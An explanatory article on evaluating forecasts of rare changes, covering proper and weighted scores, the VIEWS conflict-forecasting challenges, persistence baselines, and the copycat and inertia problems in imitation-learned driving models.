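| Forecaster | Absolute error, all cases | Absolute error, largest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
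| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

Over all cases the extremist is by far the worst, but on the largest outcomes the extremist comes first on both measures.

This happens because the unknowable part of the largest outcomes is usually large too. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. An analyst who selects the cases where the outcome was large is using information that no forecaster had.

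The ranking is correct again when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicts even large outcomes almost correctly. Rare label changes are usually hard to predict, so the dilemma is likely to matter for them.

### Why a proper score stops being proper

The Brier score, like the ranked probability score, is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities do best on average. This takes one line to show. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a change is q but states p. The expected score is

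q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if p equals q. The ranked probability score sums one Brier score for each point where an ordered scale can be split in two, so honest probabilities minimise it too.

The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is at most 1, while the logarithmic score is infinite if the forecaster gave the event no chance and it happens. Copying the last label gives every change a probability of zero, so an analyst who uses the logarithmic score has to give persistence a probability below 1, such as 1 − r for no change.

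Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability of a change, p, and the outcome (1 for a change, 0 for no change), a forecaster who believes the probability is q has an expected penalty of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This is lowest at p = 0 whenever q is below one half, so a forecaster who believes a change has a 40% chance would minimize the expected penalty by stating 0%.

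Now suppose the analyst starts with a proper score and multiplies it by w on changed cases, so that they count for more. Lerch and colleagues give the general result for weights that depend on the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, the best probability to state is no longer q but

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

If changed cases count five times as much as stable ones, a forecaster who believes the chance of a change is 5% can expect the best score by saying 21%. If only changed cases count, saying 100% gets the best score, whatever the true chance.

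The invented data show how far this can distort a ranking. One forecaster in the table gives a 40% chance of change to 50 cases, of which 20 change, and a 3.2% chance to the other 950, of which 30 change. These forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning changes occur as often as the stated probabilities imply.

| Stated chance of a change | Brier score, all 1,000 cases | Brier score, 50 changed cases only |
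|---|---|---|
| 40% or 3.2%, calibrated | 0.041 | 0.71 |
| Always 5% | 0.048 | 0.90 |
| Always 0%, as in copying | 0.050 | 1.00 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| Always 100% | 0.950 | 0.00 |

Scoring only the changed cases reverses the order of the last three rows and gives a perfect score to the forecaster who always expects a change.

Training a model with extra weight on changes has the same effect. Fracarolli and Riezler counted each changed answer five times when training their change-weighted model. With two possible answers, a model trained this way on a proper score should assign a 50% probability to a change whose true chance is one in six. A one-in-six chance may be a sensible threshold for raising an alarm, but the 50% output doesn't mean that a change is as likely as not.

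### Emphasising changes without rewarding exaggeration

An analyst can safely select cases by anything known when the forecast was made. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping them by the forecast itself. An analyst can then check, for example, whether about 40% of the cases given a 40% chance of changing did change. Grouping by the last label is also safe, because that label was known when the forecast was made. An analyst who cares about outbreaks can score only the areas that were quiet at the time of the forecast, as long as the sample includes those that stayed quiet.

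Another remedy is to change the weights inside the score. On an ordered scale, the *threshold-weighted* version of the ranked probability score is

Σ w_k (F_k − O_k)²,

where w_k is the weight the analyst gives to the cut above level k, and F_k and O_k are the forecast and actual values for "level k or below". The weights depend on the levels, which the analyst fixes in advance, and not on what happened. Quiet occasions therefore still count, and the score stays proper.

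Suppose an analyst puts all the weight on the cut between levels 3 and 4 and looks at the 200 occasions in the invented data when the last level was 3. The level rose to 4 on seven of them. A forecaster who always gives a rise its true frequency of 3.5% scores 0.034, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the analyst scored only the seven rises, the first forecaster would score 0.93 and look much worse than the second, who would still score 0.25.

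In the simulation, a threshold-weighted CRPS that counts only cut points above the 95th percentile ranks the forecasters correctly again. The perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. But a forecast that copies the last value can still score well on such a measure when a high level continues. To measure foresight of changes, the analyst has to compare the forecast's score with the transition table's or define the event as a change.

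Sometimes an analyst wants to score only the changed cases, to see whether the forecaster knew which label would come next. Lerch and colleagues describe a *conditional likelihood* score for this. It divides the probability given to the actual new label by the total probability given to all changes, then takes the logarithm. Suppose the last level was 3 and a forecaster gave 30% to a rise to 4 and 10% to a fall to 2. If the level rises, the score uses 30/40, or 75%. A forecaster who doubled both probabilities would get the same score, so overstating the chance of a change gains nothing. The score also doesn't measure whether the forecaster expected a change, so testing that requires a separate Brier or logarithmic score on all cases.

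Giving extremes extra weight doesn't necessarily make the better forecaster easier to find. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one that overstated the probability of extreme outcomes, and gave each test enough data to expect five outcomes in the extreme range. For the most extreme ranges, the ordinary logarithmic score identified the correct forecast much more often than the weighted scores did. The ordinary score uses all the observations, while the weighted scores make little use of those outside the range. Weighting is more useful when the user doesn't care how well a forecaster predicts ordinary outcomes.

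### A useful forecaster who never names a change

The calibrated forecaster in the table above never puts the probability of a change above 40%. If an analyst converts each forecast to its most likely label, every forecast becomes "no change". Accuracy is then 95.0%, the capture rate is zero, and the forecaster is indistinguishable from a copying rule.

The probabilities themselves contain a good deal of information. The 50 cases with the higher probability are 5% of the total but include 40% of the changes. The Brier score for change is

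(50 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 950 × 0.032 × 0.968) / 1,000 = 0.0411,

using the unrounded 30/950 for the lower probability. Always saying 5% scores 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, so the forecaster's skill over that baseline is 14%. On the logarithmic score the two averages are 0.167 and 0.199, a skill of 16%.

A capture rate of zero can mean that a model has learned nothing about changes, or only that the probabilities it assigns to changes stay below 50%. An analyst has to look at the probabilities to tell which.

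### Turning probabilities into warnings

Someone who acts on forecasts needs a threshold at which to respond, and the right one depends on the costs. Let a missed change cost L and a false warning cost C. If the chance of a change is q, the expected cost of staying silent is qL and the expected cost of warning is (1 − q)C. A warning is worthwhile if

q > C / (C + L).

Choosing the most likely label means warning of a change only when its chance exceeds 50%. That threshold is right only if misses and false warnings are equally bad. If a miss is four times as bad as a false warning, the right threshold is 20%, and the calibrated forecaster warns on the 50 cases with a 40% chance of change. Of those warnings, 20 are correct and 30 are false. The capture rate rises from zero to 40%, and accuracy at predicting whether the level will change falls from 95% to 94%.

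The next table gives the total cost of three policies on the invented data, counting one false warning as one unit.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Never warn | Always warn | Follow the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| 4 | 20% | 200 | 950 | 150 |
| 19 | 5% | 950 | 950 | 600 |
| 50 | 2% | 2,500 | 950 | 950 |

The forecasts reduce harm only when a miss is between 1.5 and about 31 times as bad as a false warning. Below that range, no forecast is high enough to justify a warning. Above it, even the lowest forecast, 3.2%, justifies one, so the user should warn every time, like the forecaster at the start of this section.

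An analyst who picks the threshold that maximizes a measure can also weight misses against false warnings without meaning to. Peirce's measure is highest when the threshold equals the base rate, as with the solar-flare forecasts. The base rate in the invented data is 5%, so choosing the threshold this way treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false warning.

If nobody knows the losses from false warnings and misses, the Brier score is a compromise. Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a user with threshold c loses c from a false warning and 1 − c from a miss. When a change occurs, users with thresholds above the stated probability p miss it, and the average loss across all users is (1 − p)²/2. When no change occurs, users with thresholds below p get a false warning, and the average loss is p²/2. The Brier score is twice the average loss in each case.

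Half of these imaginary users consider a false warning worse than a miss, which seems unlikely among real users when the event is famine or war. An analyst who knows that real users' thresholds lie between, say, 2% and 20% can average the losses over that range instead, and the result is still a proper score.

### A competition to forecast escalation

Researchers who forecast armed conflict have tried several of these approaches in public. The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS, later VIEWS) is a project based in Uppsala and Oslo that publishes monthly conflict forecasts. In 2020 it invited teams to predict changes in the level of violence in Africa two to seven months ahead, for whole countries or for grid cells about 55 km wide.

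The target was the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths from fighting that involves a state, with one added to each count because zero has no logarithm. On this scale, a rise from 0 to 9 deaths is as large as one from 9 to 99, so an outbreak can count as much as the escalation of an existing war.

The organisers wanted to reward forecasts that got the direction right as well as the size, and they devised a score called TADDA (targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation). Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, set out the formula:

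TADDA = |forecast − outcome| + penalty.

The penalty applies only if the forecast and the outcome lie on opposite sides of a tolerance band around zero. The organisers set the edges at ±0.048, a change of about 5%. The penalty is the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge.

Suppose a team predicts that deaths will double, a log-change of 0.69, but they halve instead. The error is 1.39 and the penalty is 0.65, for a score of 2.03. A team that predicted no change would score 0.69 whether deaths halved or doubled, because only forecasts outside the band, which commit to a direction, can incur the penalty.

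No country-level entry scored better on TADDA than a forecast of no change. The independent scoring committee noticed that TADDA would favour models that rarely predicted a change, and it ranked the entries by mean squared error instead.

### Why no change won

Bracher and colleagues worked out which forecast minimises the expected TADDA score for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. If neither a rise nor a fall beyond the band has more than a 50% chance, the best forecast is the median, which then lies inside the band. In the country data for 2017 to 2019, 72% of the log-changes were exactly zero, so the median will often be zero.

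Even a forecaster who thinks a rise is likely should often predict almost no rise. If a rise has a 60% chance and a fall 30%, the best forecast is exactly 0.048, a rise of about 5%, however large the expected rise. When a fall has a 30% chance, a larger forecast is better only if the chance of a rise exceeds 65%.

Most entrants had trained their models to minimise squared error, for which the best forecast is the mean. Bracher and colleagues use an invented distribution to show that the mean can score poorly under TADDA. The forecaster in their example is 62% sure of a rise beyond the band and knows the true mean, 0.167. Forecasting that mean gives an expected TADDA score of 0.219, slightly worse than the 0.216 for predicting no change. The best forecast, about 0.06, scores 0.200.

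They then built a simple model for the competition's country data. It treats the death counts of the last nine months as nine equally likely outcomes and turns them into a single forecast in one of two ways. The table gives the errors averaged over the six lead times.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, stating the mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple model, stating the best forecast for TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
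| Weighted average of the competition entries | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

Compared with predicting no change, the combined entries have a skill of 30% on squared error but −3% on TADDA. The simple model beats no change on TADDA when its forecasts are suited to that score, but 79% of those forecasts are exactly zero, a larger share than among the outcomes. For some other window lengths, forecasts of the mean also slightly beat no change on TADDA.

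The organisers had also tried a second version that penalises a forecast of no change when violence rises or falls. The extra penalty for a missed change is only the distance from zero to the edge of the band, 0.048, so it makes little difference. Under this version, forecasting a rise larger than 5% is worthwhile only when the chance of a rise is more than two-thirds.

Squared errors can also mislead in these data, because almost nothing happens in the grid cells in most months and models that predict only zeros therefore scored well. For this reason, the organisers also reported squared errors separately for cases where violence rose, fell or stayed about the same. The figures for rises alone are open to the forecaster's dilemma, because a model that predicts rising violence everywhere would do well on them. Such a model should do badly on the other two groups, so a reader needs all three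 figures.

Bracher and colleagues suggest scoring the size of the change with an ordinary error measure and the stated probability of a rise with the Brier score. More generally, they propose asking teams for full probability forecasts, which the organisers did in the next round.

### Forecasting deaths as probabilities

In the next round, teams no longer forecast changes. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 teams forecast the number of deaths in each country or grid cell for every month from July 2024 to June 2025. Each forecast was a set of samples, normally 1,000, representing a probability distribution. Teams also submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023, using data through the previous October for each year.

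A distribution can express a small risk of a large war, but a single number can't. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but they call for different preparations.

The main score was the CRPS, for which lower is better. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of 100 deaths in a given month and otherwise has none. A forecaster who gives these probabilities scores 1 if there are no deaths and 81 if there are 100, an average of 9. A forecaster who always predicts zero deaths scores 0 or 100, an average of 10. Forecasting the small risk therefore gives a better average score, but a worse score than predicting zero in nine months out of ten.

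A secondary, logarithmic score sorted deaths into 11 bins, from zero to more than 1,000. To avoid infinite penalties, the organisers added one extra sample to every bin, which caps the penalty at 6.92. The score is therefore no longer strictly proper, but with 1,000 real samples the effect on an honest forecaster is small.

Hegre and colleagues scored several simple benchmarks on the six earlier years. These are the country-level averages, and lower is better.

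| Benchmark | CRPS | Binned logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 1.59 |
| The last observed count, with a little spread | 158.2 | 1.14 |
| The same country's last 12 monthly counts | 49.4 | 0.65 |
| Random months from any country in the last 20 years | 56.2 | 1.14 |

On CRPS, the no-change forecast, which repeats the last count, looks much worse than a forecast of no deaths, but only because of 2023. That year its average CRPS was 679, against 54 for the forecast of no deaths. It repeated the October 2022 count through all of 2023, so one month of very heavy fighting probably caused most of the error. Over the other five years it scored slightly better than the forecast of no deaths, at 54.0 against 57.5. It also does better over all six years on the logarithmic score, where the cap limits how much any one forecast can worsen the average.

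The benchmark built from the last 12 months of data, which the organisers call "conflictology", did best on both scores. Like a persistence forecast, it uses only the recent past, but it gives a range of outcomes rather than repeating the latest one. The organisers added it on the scoring committee's advice after the challenge had begun, although one team had already entered a model with the same logic.

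Forecasters can't expect to improve a proper score such as the CRPS by exaggerating, but a trivial forecast can still be hard to beat. At the grid level, where 99% of the monthly counts are zero, predicting no deaths anywhere had an average CRPS of 0.45, and none of the other benchmarks did better to two decimal places.

The teams' models also struggled to beat these benchmarks. In February 2025, before the forecast year had ended, PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge, reported that conflictology ranked first for both countries and grid cells. A model of how countries move between states of conflict, described in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), was close behind at the country level. The tree-based models in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) came closest at the grid level.

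Other models have beaten similar baselines. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) used news reports to forecast violence between pairs of opponents and compared the results with a version of conflictology. The model's average precision and F1 were almost double the baseline's for the current month and one month ahead. The advantage shrank at three months and nearly disappeared at six, so the news seems to contain early signs of violence, but only a short time ahead.

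*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that its neural network and the older VIEWS models substantially outperformed a no-change baseline, except on the Brier score, where the baseline was competitive. The paper attributes this to the baseline's conservative forecasts.

According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the German-funded challenge closed in 2025. VIEWS is now a technical partner in a Canadian challenge, which also involves forecasting deaths, along with machine-generated explanations of the models' outputs.

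Neither the CRPS nor the binned score directly shows whether a model predicts escalation, since both can reward a good forecast of a war that continues unchanged. An analyst can test this using the submitted distributions. For each country, the share of samples that exceed the last observed number of deaths by a chosen margin can serve as the forecast probability of escalation. The analyst can then compute the Brier score of these probabilities over all cases, including those where nothing changed.

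## When is copying the right forecast, and when is it a fault of the model?

Even a forecaster who knew the exact chance of every outcome would often do best to predict no change. Whether copying the last label is the best forecast depends on what the forecaster knows at the time and how the user counts errors.

The forecast that maximizes plain accuracy is the most likely label. Copying the last label is therefore optimal whenever that label is more likely to come next than any other single label. In the invented data, the level stays the same at least 93% of the time, whatever the last level was, so a forecaster who knows only the last level should always copy it. With more information, the forecaster should predict a change only when a particular new level has become more likely than the old one.

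On a numerical scale, the size of an error also matters. A forecast one level above the last one is one level closer to the outcome than copying if the level rises, and one level further away if it stays or falls. It therefore reduces the expected absolute error only if a rise is more likely than not. The same reasoning applies to falls, so copying minimizes expected absolute error when neither a rise nor a fall has a probability above one half.

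Copying can meet one condition but not the other. Suppose a level has a 40% chance of staying the same, a 30% chance of rising by one and a 30% chance of rising by two. Copying is best for accuracy, but forecasting a one-level rise has a smaller expected error (0.7 levels against 0.9) because the level has a 60% chance of rising. Now suppose the level has a 20% chance of staying the same, a 35% chance of falling by one and a 45% chance of rising by one. Forecasting a rise is best for accuracy, but copying has a smaller expected error (0.8 levels against 0.9).

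In *When Should a World Model Move?*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove the condition for absolute error and similar conditions for other scores. For squared error, the best forecast is the average change, so copying is optimal only if the expected rises and falls cancel out. If errors in one direction are penalized more heavily, the threshold of one half shifts, as the threshold for a warning does.

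In their example, a quantity has a 35% chance of falling by 1, a 40% chance of staying the same and a 25% chance of rising by 3. The accuracy row follows from the same probabilities.

| How the user counts errors | Best forecast of the change | Expected loss | Expected loss from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Squared error | +0.4 | 2.44 | 2.60 |
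| Too high costs four times as much | −1 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Too low costs four times as much | +3 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The forecaster's knowledge is the same in every row, yet the best forecast ranges from a fall of 1 to a rise of 3.

### Knowing when a change is likely without being able to forecast it

Xu and colleagues also prove that a model can rank changes almost perfectly while copying remains the best forecast in every single case. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cases never change and each of the other 50 has a 40% chance of changing. A model that can tell the two groups apart puts every change in its top 50, and its area under the ROC curve is about 0.985. But even in the top 50, staying the same has a 60% chance, so nobody can improve on copying's accuracy or its absolute error. If w is the share of cases at risk and q is their chance of changing, the area is

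1 − w(1 − q) / (2(1 − wq)),

which approaches 1 as the group at risk shrinks. With five risky cases instead of 50, it is 0.998. The ranking can still justify a warning, but it gives no reason to change the forecast itself.

Whether copying is the best forecast also depends on the direction of the possible change, not just its probability. Suppose two quantities each have a 65% chance of changing. The first is equally likely to rise or fall by 1, while the second either stays the same or rises by 1.69. Both have a variance of 0.65, so a model that outputs only the chance of a change and the variance gives the same output for both. But copying minimizes the expected absolute error for the first quantity, and forecasting the rise minimizes it for the second.

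The researchers work for the Chinese online retailer JD.com and tested the idea on its unhealthy inventory, meaning stock that is ageing, barely selling, near the end of its shelf life or otherwise hard to sell. They followed 33 products for 56 days and forecast the quantity of six types of this stock.

| Days ahead | Average error, copying | Average error, model | ROC area for whether the quantity changes |
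|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.027 | 1.030 | 0.819 |
| 7 | 3.958 | 3.967 | 0.792 |
| 14 | 6.837 | 6.850 | 0.791 |
| 30 | 13.737 | 13.759 | 0.794 |

Separate models were fairly good at ranking quantities by how likely they were to change soon, but the forecasting model never beat copying. It trailed by at most 0.3%, though only the one-day gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Other models, which forecast the size and direction of each change, did not consistently beat copying either, for any type of stock at any forecast range.

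Copying may not have been the best possible forecast for this stock. Xu and colleagues separate the question of whether any forecast could beat copying from whether a particular model's forecast does, and we can answer only the second with data from 33 products over eight weeks. Some of the ranking may also come from telling busy products apart from idle ones, as happened with the questions in the intensive-care study.

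Their practical proposal is to decide between the model and copying on separate data. An analyst sorts the cases into groups in advance, measures the model's average gain over copying in each group, and uses the model only where the gain exceeds a margin for chance. For losses between 0 and 1 the margin is

√(2 ln(G/δ) / n),

where G is the number of groups, n is the number of cases in the group and δ is the accepted risk of wrongly approving any group. On monthly series from a forecasting competition, the alternative to copying was to repeat the previous year's pattern. In the group of 2,568 series that looked most seasonal beforehand, the gain was 0.092 and the margin 0.056, so the seasonal forecast won approval. In the largest group, with 15,230 series, it did worse than copying.

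On 28,684 new series, copying had an average loss of 0.599 and the seasonal forecast 0.621. Using the seasonal forecast only in the approved group, 14% of the series, reduced the loss to 0.588. The margin was too cautious here, since approving every group with a positive average gain would have reduced the loss to 0.586.

Copying can also do much worse than a constant forecast. On monthly sales of 2,674 car parts, copying had an average error of 0.573, against 0.391 for forecasting zero sales every month. Most sales are isolated, like the high-ozone days, so copying tends to miss each one and then wrongly predict another the next month.

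### Repeating a speaker's last emotion

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, tried to forecast how a speaker will feel at their next turn and found that a copying rule beat every network they trained from scratch. Their main data are two-person conversations in which people rated each turn for valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal and dominance. They compared forecasts with ratings using the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike an ordinary correlation, also falls when forecasts are systematically too high, too low or too spread out.

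| Forecast of the next turn | Concordance |
|---|---|
| Kalman filter on the speaker's past ratings | 0.662 |
| Trained correction added to the speaker's last rating | 0.629 |
| The speaker's last rating | 0.625 |
| The last rating of whoever spoke last | 0.446 |
| Best network that forecasts directly from words and sound | 0.140 |
| The speaker's last rating, as estimated by a network | 0.071 |

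The gap between 0.625 and 0.140 comes mostly from the forecasters' different inputs. Copying used the raters' true score for the speaker's previous turn, while the direct networks used text, audio and the speaker's identity but no past scores. When the researchers replaced the true score with a network's estimate of it, copying fell to 0.071, about half the score of the best direct network. In a call centre, nobody rates each caller's mood during the call, so the direct network would be the better choice there, although neither method forecasts well.

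A fairer comparison gives the network the true last score and lets it learn only a correction. This raised the concordance from 0.625 to 0.629, and making the network up to 60 times larger hardly changed the result. The Kalman filter, a simple standard formula that blends the latest rating with earlier ones, beat both copying and the networks with a concordance of 0.662. It probably does better because it smooths out noise in individual ratings, not because it predicts changes in mood.

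Raters score the turns in order, so they might repeat their own earlier scores, as the physicians in the intensive-care study could. Wen and colleagues checked this by predicting one rater's score from a different rater's score for the speaker's previous turn. For valence, the agreement was 85% as high as when two raters scored the same turn, so most of the persistence seems to come from the speakers. For arousal it was only 40% as high, and for dominance 55%, so the raters' habits could explain more of the persistence in those scores.

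The researchers then tested whether the models could predict when a speaker's emotion was about to move unusually far from its last value. Such moves made up 23.7% of cases, so guessing would give a precision-recall area of 0.237. The models reached up to 0.305 and beat guessing in all 15 combinations of model and test fold. However, they could not predict the direction of the move, and two and three turns ahead they were right only 42% to 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

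These results resemble the case of the quantity that is equally likely to rise or fall. If a model can detect that a change is coming but not its direction, that justifies a warning but gives little reason to change the forecast. On the most changeable of the four sets of conversations, however, the models predicted departures no better than chance, so even a warning would be unreliable there.

### A car that waits at a green light

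Copying the last label is a fault when the inputs contain information that would improve the forecast and the model doesn't use it. Copying does more harm when the model's output controls something, because the last label is then the model's own last action.

Engineers often train robots and self-driving cars by imitation learning. In the case of a car, an expert drives while a recorder stores the sensor readings and the expert's actions. A network, called a policy, then learns to predict the expert's action from the readings. This is ordinary supervised learning, so researchers can score the policy on held-out recordings, like any other forecast.

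Suppose a recording samples a driver's actions ten times a second while a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds. The first 300 actions are "brake" and the next 300 are "accelerate". A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is right 99.8% of the time. Its one mistake comes when the light turns green, and it is correct again a tenth of a second later because the expert's previous action is now "accelerate". On a real road, the policy has no expert to copy, so it keeps repeating its own "brake" and the car never moves.

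Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, observed this in a driving simulator and called it the inertia problem. In the training data, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so their networks learned to link low speed with not accelerating. Extra hours of similar driving mostly add more examples in which nothing changes, and the share of test drives that failed because the car stood still rose as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 10, 50 and 100.

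To make the network rely less on the speedometer, they had it also estimate the car's speed from the camera image. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the share of completed drives from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the wider problem. Their example is a network that sees the dashboard as well as the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and never learn to look for pedestrians. The previous action is a clue of the same kind. When the researchers added it to the inputs for the video game Pong, error on held-out recordings fell, and so did the score when the policy played. They also reproduce an earlier test of two driving policies, one of which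 received the car's recent path:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert better and drove worse.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem. They point out that copying also predicts new recordings well, so the problem differs from overfitting, in which a model fits its training data but fails on new recordings. Hiding the previous action doesn't prevent copying, because a network that sees two consecutive images can usually infer what the driver did between them.

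To test for it, they trained a small network for each of six simulated robots to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone, first for the expert and then for the policy that imitated it. The imitator was more predictable every time. The network's error on the imitator's actions was about an eighth of its error on the expert's for a hopping robot, and less than a thirtieth for a humanoid. Imitators that repeated themselves more, relative to their expert, also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward.

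### Scoring the moments when the action changes

The same group explained in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* when training will favour copying. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) suppose that a share ε of the recorded frames are changepoints, where past actions don't predict the next one, and that copying has an error of 1 on those frames and 0 elsewhere. Its average error is then ε. Even a policy that drives very well won't match the expert exactly, so it has some average error E on the recordings. Training favours copying if

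E > ε.

If actions change unpredictably in 1% of frames and a good driver's average error is 2%, copying the previous action scores better, both in training and on held-out recordings. As changes become rarer, a driver has to imitate the expert more closely to match copying's score. The researchers say this argument is not fully rigorous, because some other policy might both drive better and have a lower error than copying.

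They then scored changepoints and other frames separately. In the driving simulator, a policy that saw the last few frames had a higher error at changepoints than a single-frame policy, but a lower error on the other frames. Averaging over all frames hides the higher error at changepoints, just as overall accuracy hides missed changes.

The split also suggested a remedy, giving changepoints more weight in training. To find them, the researchers trained a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions only, and marked the frames where its error was largest. The table shows the share of 100 test drives that each policy completed, averaged over repeated runs. In the last column, the policies did not receive the car's speed as an input.

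| Policy | With speed | Without speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the latest frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Sees recent frames | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Sees recent frames, more weight on changepoints | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| Sees recent frames, more weight on rare actions | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| Sees recent frames, plus 120,000 expert corrections | 35.2% | 28.3% |

Reweighting changepoints added about ten points to the success of the policy that saw recent frames. When the policies were also given the speed, this only brought it level with the policy that saw a single frame, probably because speed was the main information in the earlier frames. Without the speed as an input, a policy needed those frames, and the reweighted policy was clearly the best.

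The fourth row gives rare actions more weight, the usual remedy for class imbalance, and it did worse than no reweighting. A rare action such as a sharp turn can last for many frames, and extra weight on all of them still rewards a policy for repeating the last action.

When speed was an input, the reweighted policy drove better than the ordinary one but had a slightly higher error on held-out recordings, so choosing by that error would have selected the policy that drove worse. Without speed as an input, the reweighted policy had the lower error even on the unweighted average that the ordinary policy was trained to minimise. In that case, ordinary training led to copying even though copying wasn't the best answer by the training score.

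Too much weight on changepoints also harms the model. With very large weights, the driving policy sometimes failed to keep to its lane because it had learned too little from the ordinary frames. In the intensive-care study, extra weight on changes also led to more errors elsewhere. For driving, a closed-loop test, in which the policy controls the car and its actions affect what happens next, can show whether the better handling of changes outweighs the added errors.

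### The argument over recorded driving

Closed-loop tests need a simulator or a real car, so researchers often use open-loop tests instead. These compare a model's planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording, and the plan never affects what happens next.

In 2023 two papers questioned the most popular of these tests, which uses nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that received no camera or other sensor data about its surroundings, only the car's recent motion and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its planned positions were on average 0.29 metres from the driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for the best planner that sensed its surroundings. The researchers call their planner "an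 impractical toy" and conclude that the test needs rethinking.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected that the toy model had received the human driver's past path, which might leak information about the future. They rebuilt it with only the car's current motion and the driving command. They also added a persistence forecast, which assumes the car continues straight at its current speed.

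| Planner | Sees the road | Average error | Plans that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | no | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Network given current motion and the command | no | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| VAD | yes | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| UniAD | yes | 0.46 m | 1.6% |

In 73.9% of the data the car is driving straight ahead, so continuing as before is usually about right. The new kerb measure reverses the order of the last three rows, because it counts a mistake that a planner can't avoid without seeing the road. In tests of VAD, blank camera images barely changed its planned paths, but a false speed of 100 metres per second produced absurd ones.

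Some open-loop tests predict closed-loop driving much better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for planners that other teams had tested both ways. Across seven planners, distance from the human's path was a poor predictor of how well the planner drove in a simulator. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving, but the seven pairs they list give only about −0.14. A newer open-loop score, which checks whether the planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight planners.

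Eight planners is a small sample, and their open-loop ranking didn't fully predict their closed-loop results. The planner with the best collision score ranked third in the open-loop test but fifth in the simulator, where it lost points for driving too slowly. The newer score also covers only the four seconds after a recorded position, so it can't measure how small errors accumulate over a whole journey.

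### Letting the model drive

For example, *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. On 273 moments from real recordings with a stationary object ahead, 2.5% of its plans hit the object. In simulated scenes with an obstacle in the car's own lane, 58.1% did.

The failure was hard to foresee from the recordings because they contained hardly any cases that required braking. Most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and human drivers rarely get into the dangerous situations that would test the model. A test set that lacks the most important changes can therefore fail to reveal copying, even if the analyst scores changes separately.

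The model then drove in a simulator built from real scenes. Placing a stopped car 40 metres ahead raised the share of drives with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five, though gentle braking would have been enough to avoid it. In a second test, a car already driving ahead came to a stop. The model had to brake to avoid hitting it in 24 scenes, and hit it in 13 of them. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second, so it wasn't simply holding its speed, but it braked too little.

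The model had the information it needed, since a simple classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's internal image data almost perfectly (ROC area 0.998). But removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned speed and distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The model was also already able to plan a stop, because it avoided the stopped car in all 24 scenes when the researchers added an outside signal that used the obstacle's exact position to steer the plan away from it.

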